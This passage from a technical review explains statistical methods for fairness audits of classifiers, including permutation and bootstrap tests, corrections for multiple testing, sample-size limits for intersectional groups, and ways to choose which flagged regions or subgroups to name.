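Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests in other ways. They decide against comparing every pair of subgroups, because the correction would then hide even sizeable differences. Thirty subgroups make 435 pairs. If p-values are counted from shuffles, each pairwise test would need at least 43,499 shuffles at the 1% level that meval uses in its plots, compared with 2,999 if each subgroup is tested once. Users can also set a minimum subgroup size and limit how many attributes a subgroup combines.

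A case study of skin-lesion images found significant differences in accuracy between subgroups but none in AUC. The researchers attribute the accuracy differences mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each subgroup. Correcting for the number of tests can't show whether a metric is suitable for comparing subgroups.

Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging from certifying. Flagging means finding groups whose disparity exceeds some tolerance, such as a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. Certifying means showing that a group's disparity is within the tolerance. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags.

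To certify groups, they compute bounds that hold for all of them at once:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the audit data and recompute every group's disparity.
2. Measure how far each one moved from its value in the real data, scaled for group size, and keep the largest movement.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of these largest movements, $t^*$.
4. Use $t^*$ to set a margin around every group's observed disparity.

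This is a maximum statistic as well, so it accounts for overlap. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower bound for a group containing at least 1% of the data is

$$\hat\epsilon(G) - \frac{t^*\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{P_n(G)}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the observed disparity, $P_n(G)$ the group's share of the data and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the metric across everyone. A group one quarter the size gets a margin twice as wide. Below 1% the margin grows much faster, and halving the group makes it four times as wide.

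With a tolerance of five points, an interval from −1 to 3 certifies the group, and one from 6 to 12 shows a violation. An interval from −2 to 8 is inconclusive, so the auditor needs more data.

Cherian and Candès flag groups by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to p-values from a normal curve, using the bootstrap only to estimate each standard deviation. A few hundred bootstrap samples can therefore give very small p-values, but these depend on the curve being accurate far out in its tail. Benjamini–Hochberg isn't valid for every kind of dependence between the p-values, but they prove that it controls the false discovery rate in large samples for separate groups, and for overlapping groups with a yes/no metric, if the comparison value is known in advance. In tests on income data where they had to estimate that value, the false discovery rate still stayed far below the 10% they had allowed.

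They also audited 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, with the same 10% limit. The method flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. In another analysis, they certified with 90% confidence that, among defendants COMPAS labelled high-risk, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. This difference is in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica had criticised.

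### The case for the bootstrap and the case for permutation

The bootstrap's main advantage is that it can test for a disparity of any size. An ordinary permutation test shows only how large a gap chance would produce if the true gap were zero. It doesn't show whether an observed gap of eight points is compatible with a true gap of five, so it can't be used to certify that a group's gap is within a tolerance.

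The bootstrap also keeps real unfairness in the resampled data. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* contrasts methods that force every null hypothesis to be true in the resampled data with methods that resample the original data and then subtract the observed values. In the second approach, a badly treated district keeps its low approval rate in every bootstrap sample, so the auditor doesn't need to assume that chance variation would look the same if the classifier were fair everywhere.

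The drawback is lower accuracy in small samples. Cherian and Candès tested their bounds on the squared errors of a regression model, over many overlapping intervals of its input. The 90% bounds should have held for every interval at once in 90% of trials. They held in 81% of trials with 200 data points and 88% with 1,600. Small groups are a particular problem because the estimated variance is again zero when a classifier approves every member. Cherian and Candès recommend using the standard deviation across everyone, which avoids this problem but can lead to wrong conclusions about groups whose results vary unusually widely.

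A permutation test, by contrast, can be exact even for small groups. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) object in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* that it assumes identical distributions in all groups and requires repeated variance estimation. Exactness does depend on identical distributions, but studentising the test statistic and using variance formulas address most of these concerns.

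Tang and colleagues' own method calculates its p-values from a chi-squared distribution. They issue a "certificate of fairness" when the test fails to reject a disparity of zero. This rule is a mistake, because a company could improve its chances of a certificate by supplying less data. By contrast, less data widens Cherian and Candès's bounds, which makes a certificate harder to get.

An auditor who searches many small groups for any sign of unfairness should use a permutation test. An auditor who has to state how large a disparity is, or show that it is small, needs bounds. These bounds should be trusted only for groups with a reasonable amount of data.

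### Several metrics, protected classes or model versions

Auditors often compare several metrics at once, such as true and false positive rates. Their scores may be on different scales, so taking the largest score overall would let one metric dominate. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* solves this problem in genetics by converting scores to p-values, using a single set of shuffles. For an audit, the steps are:

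1. For each metric, find the largest score over all candidates on the real data and on every shuffle.
2. Rank these maxima separately for each metric, and turn each rank into a p-value.
3. For every data set, real or shuffled, keep its smallest p-value across the metrics.
4. The overall p-value is the share of data sets, including the real one, whose smallest p-value is at most that of the real data.

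Suppose the real data rank first among 1,000 data sets on one of three metrics. If there are no ties, at most three data sets can rank first on at least one metric, so the overall p-value is at most 0.003. A Bonferroni correction also gives 0.003, but the overall p-value drops to 0.002 if the same shuffle ranks first on both of the other metrics.

The auditor should take the largest score within each metric before converting to p-values, rather than convert each candidate's score separately. With 2,000 independent candidates and 999 shuffles, about 86% of the data sets would rank first on at least one candidate. Converting each score separately would therefore give even an extremely unfair classifier an overall p-value near 0.86.

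The metrics can share shuffles only if the same kind of shuffle is valid for all of them, as it is for true and false positive rates. A test of overall positive rates needs a different shuffle. When the shuffles differ, the auditor can run separate tests and apply Holm's correction.

The same applies to the conditional bias scan, where each protected class needs its own permutation test. Boxer and colleagues describe four general kinds of scan, so an auditor who ran all four on 14 protected classes would have 56 tests to correct. Holm's first limit would then be 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. With 999 shuffles per scan, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so no result could be significant. The auditor would need at least 1,119 shuffles per scan.

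A developer may also want to test ten versions of a model on the same people. The auditor should use the same shuffles of the group labels for all ten versions, keeping each person's ten predictions together. Similar versions then tend to have high scores on the same shuffles, and the maximum method takes this into account. One badly biased version doesn't distort the results for the fair ones, because each version's score depends only on the labels and its own predictions.

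Choosing a version afterwards is riskier. Suppose all ten versions are unfair and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. If the results were independent, at least one version would escape detection 89% of the time, and a developer who released that version could say it had passed an audit. Correcting for ten tests increases this risk because it makes unfairness harder to detect in each version.

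*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) covers the related problem of certifying model settings that have all been tested on the same data. It recommends the Westfall–Young method where a valid shuffle exists, because Bonferroni and Holm lose power when the p-values are strongly dependent. But the developer cannot use shuffling to certify that a disparity is within a tolerance. That would require bootstrap bounds that hold for all ten versions at once, or testing the chosen version on new people.

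## How correction and group size affect what is detected

Every correction for many tests works by demanding stronger evidence, so it also makes real unfairness easier to miss. An auditor can work out the cost before collecting any data. With a Bonferroni correction for $m$ tests, the smallest gap that a test will detect with 80% power is about

$$\text{gap} = \left(z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{0.8}\right)\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

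where $n$ is the number of people in the group, $r$ is the positive rate in a much larger population, and $z_q$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $q$ of the curve below it. The square root is the standard deviation of the group's observed rate. The first $z$ is the number of standard deviations a gap must reach to be significant. The second, 0.84, is a safety margin, because a true gap exactly at the threshold would reach significance only half the time.

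For a region of 400 people and a positive rate of 62%, the standard deviation is 2.43 percentage points. One planned test at the 5% level needs $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard deviations, or 6.8 points. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Number of tests | Detectable gap, group of 400 | Detectable gap, group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 19.2 points |
| 100 | 10.5 points | 29.7 points |
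| 2,000 | 12.3 points | 34.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 15.3 points | 43.2 points |

Group size matters more than the number of tests. A single planned test of 50 people has less power than a search through a million groups of 400 people each. Going from one test to 2,000 reduces power as much as shrinking the group from 400 people to 123. The normal approximation is rough for groups as small as 50, but its error is small compared with these differences.

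A permutation test on the maximum usually loses less power than Bonferroni when candidates overlap. On the mortgage map, with 5,000 cells and the stricter 0.005 level, the threshold of 9.6 corresponds to about 4.4 standard deviations, so a cell with 400 applications needs a gap of about 12.7 points for 80% power. Bonferroni at the same level would require about 13.9 points.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula that allows for a comparison group of any size and a tolerated gap. A tolerance makes unfair gaps harder to detect. If the auditor objects only to gaps above five points, the true gap in the 400-person region has to be about 11.8 points before a single planned test will usually detect it. The formula overestimates the number of people needed by about 27%, because it uses the two-sided threshold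 for a one-sided hypothesis.

The number of people an audit needs also depends on the metric. In their income-prediction example, auditing the true positive rate took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing the positive rate, mainly because only people whose true label is positive count towards the true positive rate.

### Why intersecting attributes need so much data

Each extra yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a ten-point gap in any of them, with the same 62% positive rate, 80% power and a Bonferroni correction. If all the groups are equally large, the audit needs roughly:

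| Yes/no attributes | Groups | People per group | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 380 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 570 | 580,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 750 | 25 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 940 | 980 million |

The correction accounts for little of this growth. Going from five to 20 attributes raises the number of people needed per group only 2.5 times, but it multiplies the number of groups by 32,768.

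No test can avoid the problem if the auditor samples people at random and wants to know about the single worst group. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* that distinguishing a perfectly fair classifier from one with a worst gap of $\epsilon$ requires a sample size at least proportional to $|\mathcal{G}|/\epsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of equally common groups. Because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so does the required sample size.

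They calculate that with 50,000 people, a gap of ten points and 18 yes/no attributes, no test can achieve an average error rate of even 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing. For an error rate of 5%, the same formula lowers the limit to about 1,900 groups, or ten attributes. Staying within that limit doesn't guarantee that a test will succeed, and the table above suggests that an ordinary corrected test would need more than ten times as many people.

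They propose testing something weaker, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst part of a distribution. In an audit, it could be the average gap among the 10% of groups with the largest gaps. The required sample then grows only with $\sqrt{|\mathcal{G}|}$, if the auditor keeps the 10% and the gap fixed.

This works because the test needs only two people from a group. It estimates how often two members of the same group both get a positive result. If the groups have different rates, this happens more often than for two people picked from the whole population. Pairs from the same group appear even in fairly small samples, for the same reason that shared birthdays do. In effect, the test measures how much the true rates vary between groups. MeanVar was meant to measure this too, but it also counts chance variation as unfairness.

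The drawback is that averaging can hide a single badly treated group. With 1,024 equally weighted groups, a 50-point gap in one of them adds only about half a point to the average for the worst 10%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the test may overlook rare groups. The test is useful for deciding whether disparities are widespread, but it can't replace a search for a particular group with a serious problem.

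They also prove that if an auditor can choose which groups to sample, the number of people needed doesn't depend on the number of groups. The bound is proportional to $1/(\epsilon^4(1-\alpha)^2)$, where $1-\alpha$ is the share of groups in the average. For a ten-point gap and the worst 10% of groups, that is a million people times a constant. In their simulations, 100 people were enough for 1,024 groups, but the disparity was very large, with a positive rate of 5% in a fifth of the groups and 50% in the rest.

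### FairTree and the choice of statistic

Power also depends on whether the statistic responds to the kind of unfairness present. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) compares two tests that look for subgroups where a model's predictions are worse. The first, a permutation test, compares the gap in average squared error between two groups with the gaps that appear after shuffling group membership, 5,000 times by default. For a variable such as age, it tries every possible cut point.

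The second is a fluctuation test, which comes from econometrics and needs no shuffling. It sorts people by a variable and adds up their errors, counting overpredictions as positive and underpredictions as negative. If the variable doesn't matter, the running total fluctuates around zero with a known distribution. A total that moves too far from zero indicates that the average error changes somewhere along the variable. A second running total, of squared errors after removing the average, tests whether the errors become more spread out.

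Both versions of FairTree apply a Bonferroni correction across the variables. If any variable is significant, the algorithm splits the data at the point of strongest evidence and tests each part again. The result is a decision tree of subgroups.

Debelak tested the two methods on artificial essay scores. True scores ran from 1 to 4, and the predictions were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 before rounding to whole scores. There were five yes/no variables, and only one affected the predictions, by lowering the average for half the sample. The design covered four sample sizes and six effect sizes, with a stated 1,000 data sets for each combination. (The permutation test's rates are all multiples of 0.002, so its results may come from 500.)

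The comparison also included SliceLine, a 2021 tool that searches for subgroups with high average loss. SliceLine found nothing in any condition at its default setting, so the table shows a tuned setting chosen for sensitivity. These are the shares of data sets in which each method flagged any variable, for samples of 500:

| Shift in average prediction | Permutation test | Fluctuation test | SliceLine, tuned |
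|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.256 |
| 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.650 | 0.282 |
| 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.935 | 0.339 |
| 0.30 | 0.350 | 1.000 | 0.656 |
| 0.40 | 0.878 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

Across all sample sizes, the false alarm rate was 3.2–5.4% for the permutation test and 2.0–4.6% for the fluctuation test. Tuned SliceLine gave false alarms in 94% of samples of 100 people, 76% of samples of 200 and 3% of samples of 1,000. Its detection rates in small samples are therefore weak evidence that it can detect unfairness. At the smaller shifts in the table, it flagged unfair data about as often as fair data.

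At a shift of 0.20, the permutation test reported a finding in 9% of data sets, but only 56% of those findings named the right variable, so it found the real problem in about 5% of data sets. Doubling the sample to 1,000 raised the share of data sets with any finding to 17%, compared with 100% for the fluctuation test.

The permutation test has low power mainly because it squares the errors before comparing them, which hides most of a small shift, and not because it shuffles. A shift of 0.20 changes the average signed error by 0.20, which is about 3.9 standard deviations with two groups of 250. It changes the average squared error by only about 0.045, or 1.0 standard deviation, because many predictions that were too high become more accurate. At the 1% level that Bonferroni sets for five variables, a permutation test would have a power of about 5% with squared errors, as in the simulation,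 and about 90% with signed errors. The correction has a smaller effect, since the power with squared errors would still be only about 16% without it.

Debelak's other results support the explanation that the permutation test does well when the unfairness changes the quantity the test measures. When two groups differed only in the spread of their errors, the permutation test identified the problem correctly 93% of the time and the fluctuation test 83%. When they differed only in average error, the figures were 47% and 89%.

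Another simulation kept the sample at 500 and the shift at 0.25 but varied the size of the affected minority:

| People in the minority | Permutation test | Fluctuation test | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.315 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.282 | 0.908 | 0.031 |
| 150 | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 0.384 | 0.998 | 0.213 |
| 250 | 0.342 | 0.999 | 0.362 |

The fluctuation test's sharp drop at 50 people is partly because it uses the same threshold for the running total everywhere, although the total varies less near either end of the ordering. At the 5% level, the gap has to reach about 2.7 standard deviations if the minority is half the sample, but 4.5 if it is a tenth. A permutation test on studentised signed errors doesn't have this problem. By the normal approximation, it would detect the shift among 50 people about 62% of the time, even at the 1% level.

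In seven more realistic scenarios, with 200 data sets each, the fluctuation test again usually detected more. When the shift affected only boys writing on one topic, it flagged a variable in every data set, compared with 55% for the permutation test. Its sensitivity was a drawback when gender was correlated with essay topic and only topic affected the predictions, because the fluctuation test then named the right cause in 66% of its findings, compared with 87% for the permutation test.

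Debelak recommends the fluctuation test, which was also about 1,200 times faster than the permutation test on census data (21.6 milliseconds versus 26.4 seconds). This is reasonable for continuous variables and large samples, but for small minorities the evidence supports keeping the permutation test and changing the statistic. An auditor worried about both kinds of error can run one test on signed errors and another on their spread, though this requires one more correction.

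### Learning where to look

An auditor can also use part of the data to decide what to test. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, test whether a classifier's predicted probabilities are wrong by more than a chosen tolerance for any subgroup, without listing subgroups at all. The version that looks for probabilities that are too low works like this:

1. On one part of the data, train several models to predict the classifier's errors from people's attributes.
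2. On the rest, sort people by their predicted error, largest first. Add up their actual errors beyond the tolerance, giving more weight to people with larger predicted errors.
3. Keep the highest total that any of the models reaches at any point.
4. Redraw the outcomes many times from the classifier's probabilities plus the tolerance, and repeat steps 2 and 3 to find the threshold.

If the models have learned where the classifier goes wrong, the real errors are concentrated at the start of the list and the total rises quickly. The guarantee on false alarms holds for any sample size, however bad the models are. Feng and colleagues also give a cross-validated version that uses all the data for both purposes, but its guarantee is only approximate.

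The paper proves that trying more models reduces power only slightly, because the number of models enters its bound on power only through a logarithm. With 1,000 people in the test part, going from one model to 20 increases the relevant term by about 14%. Trying several kinds of model is useful because one kind may miss the errors. In the paper's simulations, random forests were poor at finding the mistakes of another random forest, and a different method found more.

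The cross-validated test had the highest power in every comparison, including audits of a hospital readmission model and a classifier of toxic comments. The readmission model overestimated risk for what looked like a small subgroup, while the comment classifier underestimated toxicity much more widely. In the simulations, though, the badly calibrated subgroups made up between 30% and 80% of the population, so they provide little evidence about power for a group of 50 among thousands. If the training data include only a few members of the affected group, the models are unlikely to learn that it is different.

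### Choices that recover power

The most direct remedy is to collect more data about small groups. If a group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample of 10,000 includes about 50 of its members. Adding 350 more members would reduce the detectable gap for a planned test from 19.2 points to 6.8, while adding 350 random applicants would hardly reduce it. For a comparison of two groups, Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the sample in proportion to the metric's standard deviation in each group, which means roughly equal numbers when the groups' rates are similar.

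Cutting the number of candidate regions from 2,000 to 100 lowers the detectable gap for a group of 400 people only from 12.3 to 10.5 points. A one-sided test lowers the detectable gap from 6.8 to 6.0 points for one planned group, but only from 12.3 to 11.9 in the search of 2,000 regions, because testing in one direction just halves the number of tests.

Auditors can detect smaller gaps in groups they already have reason to worry about by testing those groups separately. Suppose people have complained about ten of the 2,000 regions. The auditor could test those ten at a combined 4% level and search all 2,000 at 1%, which keeps the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5%. The detectable gap for the ten falls from 12.3 to 9.0 points, and for the rest it rises only to 13.1. The auditor could instead test one planned group at the full 5% level and continue to the search only if the result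 is significant. This gives the test of that group the most power, but the audit ends if the result is not significant.

Setting a minimum group size also reduces the number of tests. This helps the Bonferroni correction most, because tiny groups rarely produce the highest likelihood ratio on a shuffled map and so barely affect the permutation threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) keeps small intersectional groups in the audit and uses a Bayesian test for them, because the normal approximation fails at that size. The Bayesian test measures uncertainty more accurately, but small groups still provide little evidence.

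Some measures exclude small groups without stating a minimum size. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a definition of fairness by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail, even if the classifier is wrong about every member. A stated minimum size is better if the auditor lists the smaller groups as untested, because readers can then see who was left out.

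Pooling similar groups makes a gap they share much easier to detect, but it can hide a gap that only one of them has. If eight groups of 50 all have the same gap, combining them lowers the detectable gap in a search of 2,000 from 34.7 to 12.3 points. If one group has a gap of 34.7 points and the other seven have none, the pooled gap is only 4.3 points, and the test will almost certainly miss it. The auditor should pool groups that are likely to face the same treatment, such as neighbouring villages served by one branch, and should choose them before seeing the outcomes.

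### What to report when nothing is significant

An audit may find no significant subgroup simply because it had too little data. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to set the burden of proof. The optimist assumes that the model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist assumes that it performs too badly for some group until the data rule this out.

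Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and it is right for 60% of the people in one group. With 50 people in the group, the 90% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the optimist passes the model. With 400 people, the interval runs from 56% to 64%, so the optimist fails it. The pessimist fails the model in both cases. The optimist's rule therefore rewards collecting less data, as does Tang and colleagues' certificate of fairness.

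Himmelreich and colleagues found that the optimist's measure mostly improved with more data on standard fairness data sets. But they retrained the models as the data grew, so the models were also getting better. The result therefore doesn't show that the measure would improve with more data in an audit of a finished model.

To show that a group is treated fairly, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. Showing that a group's positive rate is no more than five points below everyone else's requires about 580 people. This assumes that the true rates are both 62%, that the auditor planned the test in advance, and that 80% power is enough.

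When that isn't possible, the auditor should at least report how large a gap the test could have detected. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) does this in an audit of models for 16 simulated diseases. It measures the gap between age groups as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. However, the smallest gap the researchers expected to detect was 0.33, so they do not conclude that the models treat age groups equally.

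Roy and colleagues' calculation of the smallest detectable gap is too pessimistic for some attributes. Seven of the 15 attributes had average gaps below the calculated minimum, yet their gaps were significant for all 16 diseases. The calculation assumes that both groups being compared are as small as the smallest group, but the largest gap may be between two bigger groups. An auditor should calculate the detectable gap for each comparison from the sizes of the two groups involved.

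*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the observed gap, a confidence interval, the group's size and the detectable gap, and calling a group "unresolved" if its result is not significant. In its simulations, a planted gap of 15 points was significant in about 9% of runs when the group had five relevant cases and about 95% when it had 120.

For a group of 50 with an approval rate of 52%, compared with 62% elsewhere, the entry might read: "This group's approval rate is 10 points lower than the rate elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 24 points lower to 4 points higher. The difference is not significant after a search of 2,000 regions, which had an 80% chance of detecting a 35-point gap." That interval is for this group alone. Adjusting for the search widens it to between about 40 points lower and 20 points higher.

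If a group is too small for any of this to be informative, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* advises looking at how the system makes its decisions, including the features it uses and the organisation's documented practices. The auditor could read the files for the five refused applications in the Iowa cell.

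## Deciding which groups to name after a significant result

When the largest disparity is significant, the auditor can conclude that the classifier treats people differently somewhere. Naming a particular district takes more evidence, because a district's disparity can be significant even when nothing unusual has happened there.

### Listing every region above the threshold

Most audits name every candidate whose score passes the threshold set for the maximum score. Sacharidis and colleagues rank these candidates by score and present the top ones as evidence, while Lettich and colleagues keep all of them for further analysis. The threshold limits the chance of flagging a region whose rate is really the same as the rate outside it. It does not protect against flagging a region when the two rates differ because of a problem in another region.

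Suppose a bank receives 5,000 applications from each of ten districts. It approves 20% of them in one district and 60% in each of the other nine. The scan compares each district with the rest of the map:

| | Badly treated district | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate inside | 20% | 60% |
| Approval rate outside | 60% | 55.6% |
| Gap | 40 points lower | 4.4 points higher |
| Gap in standard deviations | 54 | 6.0 |

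In a search of ten districts, a gap has to reach about 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The gaps in all ten districts are well above that, so the audit names nine districts as favoured, even though the bank treats all nine the same.

The null hypothesis for a district is that its approval rate equals the rate elsewhere. This is false for all ten districts, so the nine findings are technically true positives. A stricter correction for multiple tests therefore isn't the answer, and collecting more data makes the problem worse. With only 500 applications per district, the nine gaps would each be 1.9 standard deviations and none would be significant.

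The distortion makes an ordinary region appear to differ by $s$ times the real gap, where $s$ is the badly treated region's share of the people outside the ordinary region. Here that is one ninth of 40 points. On the mortgage map the effect is small. The northern Californian cell holds about 4% of the applications and its approval rate is 23 points above the rest, so it makes every other cell look about 0.9 points worse. A cell would need more than 50,000 applications for a difference that small to pass the threshold. The distortion matters when the map has a few large regions, or when the affected area is large.

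Reporting the direction of each gap helps, because otherwise the audit would list ten "unfair" districts without showing that nine of them have the higher rate. Searching only for low approval rates would list only the right district. But if the bank approved 95% in one district and 60% in the other nine, the same search would flag all nine as badly treated, at 5.4 standard deviations each. *Improving Disease Risk Estimation in Small Areas* (2025) searches for high-risk and low-risk clusters separately, because a two-tailed test can make the low-risk ones harder to find. An auditor can also run separate searches for high and low approval rates, each at half the significance level.

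A tolerance also helps in some cases. Lettich and colleagues leave for a later step the decision about whether a significant gap exceeds what policy allows, such as five points. A five-point tolerance would drop the nine gaps of 4.4 points. But with five districts instead of ten, the gaps would be ten points and would stay on the list.

### Removing the strongest region and scanning again

A better remedy is to take the worst region out of everyone else's comparison group. Zhang, Assunção and Kulldorff (2010), in *Spatial Scan Statistics Adjusted for Multiple Clusters*, do this one region at a time:

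1. Run the scan and its significance test on the whole map.
2. If the highest-scoring region is significant, delete it and everyone in it, as if it were a lake.
3. Run the whole test again on what is left, with fresh simulations.
4. Stop when the highest-scoring region is no longer significant.

In the ten-district example, deleting the badly treated district leaves nine districts with the same approval rate, so the spurious gaps disappear and the audit names only the deleted district. The step-down method of Westfall and Young would not remove these gaps, because it takes significant candidates off the list but keeps their residents in the comparison groups of all the others.

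Rescanning can also reveal a region that a stronger one was masking. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed breast cancer deaths in the northeastern United States, where the ordinary scan had found one significant cluster, from New York City to Philadelphia. The Boston area had 5,966 deaths against 5,726 expected, which was not significant (p = 0.40). The high rate around New York had raised Boston's expected number. Without New York and Philadelphia, Boston's expected number fell to 5,565, its score rose from 5.5 to 16.8 and its p-value fell to 0.0001.

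Their simulations suggest that the procedure keeps false alarms near the intended rate. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of nine kinds of cluster, with 600 cases in 245 counties and one true cluster in each data set. At the 5% level, rescanning reported a nonexistent second cluster in 4.2–5.9% of data sets. When there were two true clusters, rescanning found the second more often than the ordinary scan did. Power rose only from 0.900 to 0.909 for one pair of single-county clusters, but from 0.440 to 0.840 for 16-county clusters around Pittsburgh and New York.

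Deleting each cluster before rescanning changes the comparison group. Rescanning turned one significant breast cancer cluster into six, which together contain 69% of all the deaths. The last was Albany, with 2,336 deaths against 2,156 expected (p = 0.04). That expected number is based on the counties left after five deletions. The published figures imply that Albany's expected number at the rate for the whole Northeast would be about 2,328. Its death rate was almost exactly average, and it looked high only because the scan had already deleted most of the places with high rates.

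An auditor who rescans should therefore report two gaps for each region, one measured against the whole map and one against the people left at the end. If the named regions hold most of the population, calling them unusual makes little sense. If the bank approved 20% in five districts and 60% in the other five, rescanning could not establish which half shows its normal practice, so the report should just give the two rates.

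The auditor can also use the median district rate as a clean baseline, but has to recompute it on every shuffle. The median is 60% in the ten-district example, and it stays close to the normal rate as long as the bank treats clearly fewer than half of the districts unusually. Excluding every flagged region at once works less well, because it would leave nobody to compare with in that example. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the strongest cluster on the map and replacing its cases with the number expected at the outside rate, but this gave false alarms in up to 7.1% of data sets, and they recommend deleting the cluster.

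If the auditor has a reliable rate from outside the data, no region can distort another's comparison, so the auditor does not need to rescan to correct for such distortion. Zhang and Neill's bias scan has this advantage when it takes the classifier's probabilities as given, because it compares each subgroup's outcomes with the classifier's predictions for that subgroup.

If the deleted region covers only part of the affected area, the rest may appear as a second finding. Zhang and colleagues tested also deleting up to 50 neighbouring counties, but this hardly changed the false alarm rate, and the largest buffer slightly reduced power. It is probably simpler to delete only the region itself and describe adjacent findings in the same direction as one area.

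### Choosing among overlapping regions

A badly treated neighbourhood usually makes many regions significant, because every candidate region that overlaps it shows part of the same gap. Suppose a bank approves 32% of 400 applicants in one neighbourhood and 62% of everyone else on a large map. A larger square containing the neighbourhood and 1,200 other applicants has an approval rate of 54.5%. The neighbourhood scores about 74 and the square about 19. Both scores are far above the mortgage map's threshold of 9.6, even though the bank treats three quarters of the applicants in the square normally.

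The common rule is to keep a significant region only if it does not overlap one with a higher score. *A signature-based spatial scan statistic for functional data* (2025) follows this rule and compares each remaining region's score with the null distribution of the maximum score, which it describes as rather conservative. In the example, the rule keeps the neighbourhood and drops the square. The 28 squares that Sacharidis and colleagues kept depend on the order in which they processed the centres. Sorting all the squares by score first would avoid this.

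The rule depends on the ranking, and the best few candidates often score nearly the same. In that case the auditor can report the area that all the top candidates share and describe the surrounding area as uncertain. The auditor can also check the people who are in the larger region but not in the smaller one. Here their approval rate is 62%, so nothing suggests that the problem extends to them. The same check works for attributes. If a bank approves 30% of women under 25 but 60% of older women and 60% of men, the auditor should name women under 25, even though the result for all women is significant too.

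### What happens when an audit keeps every overlap

Lettich and colleagues measured how much an audit loses by keeping every significant candidate. No suitable real data exist for groups defined by the places their members regularly visit, so the researchers simulated the daily lives of 100,000 people in Atlanta over ten days and counted a stay of at least ten minutes as a stop.

To create unfairness, the researchers rotated and shifted random census areas, then resized them until the right number of people had stopped in each one. They gave those people a different rate of positive decisions. In the default setting, 400 people had stopped in both of two areas, and their rate differed from everyone else's by 40 percentage points. The researchers varied one feature at a time, with 1,000 data sets for each of 21 settings. Only 17 settings are distinct, because the default appears in all five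 comparisons. They searched the 40 grids described earlier, ran 999 shuffles on each data set and tested at the 1% level.

The results for groups of different sizes, combining the findings from all the grids, were:

| Size of the affected group | Power | Share of affected people flagged | Share of flagged people truly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 0.904 | 0.773 | 0.384 |
| 300 people | 0.986 | 0.866 | 0.262 |
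| 400 people | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.193 |
| 500 people | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.162 |
| 600 people | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.135 |

The last two columns are averages over the data sets where the method detected something. The method is very good at detecting that a problem exists, but it gets worse at identifying who is affected as more people are affected. The figures imply that it flags roughly 400 people when 200 are affected, and more than 4,000 when 600 are affected.

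Larger gaps have the same effect:

| Gap in positive rate | Power | Share of affected people flagged | Share of flagged people truly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.451 | 0.671 | 0.595 |
| 30 points | 0.942 | 0.816 | 0.352 |
| 40 points | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.193 |
| 50 points | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.117 |
| 60 points | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.065 |

Lettich and colleagues explain this by the groups' boundaries, which get longer as the groups grow, and by the stronger signal in candidates that cross them. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect should be. Suppose a candidate contains all $a$ affected people and $n$ people in total. If the real gap is $D$, the candidate's gap is $aD/n$, and its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single decision. If the threshold is $z^*$ standard deviations, the candidate passes as long as

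$$n \le \left(\frac{aD}{\sigma z^*}\right)^2.$$

The largest candidate that passes therefore grows with the square of both $a$ and $D$, and the share of its members who are affected shrinks in proportion to $1/(aD^2)$. Tripling the number of affected people should cut that share to a third, from 0.384 to 0.128, and the simulations gave 0.135. Tripling the gap should cut it to a ninth, from 0.595 to 0.066, and the simulations gave 0.065. The intermediate figures for the gap fit less well, but the pattern is clear. Most of the wrongly flagged people were flagged because they share a candidate with badly treated people, not because of chance, so a stricter significance level would help only a little.

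Other features of the unfairness mattered less for detection. Power was at least 0.996 with one, two or three affected groups, and with one, two or three areas in a group's pattern. The share of flagged people who were truly affected stayed between 0.10 and 0.20. Requiring up to five stops in each area, instead of one, hardly changed the results.

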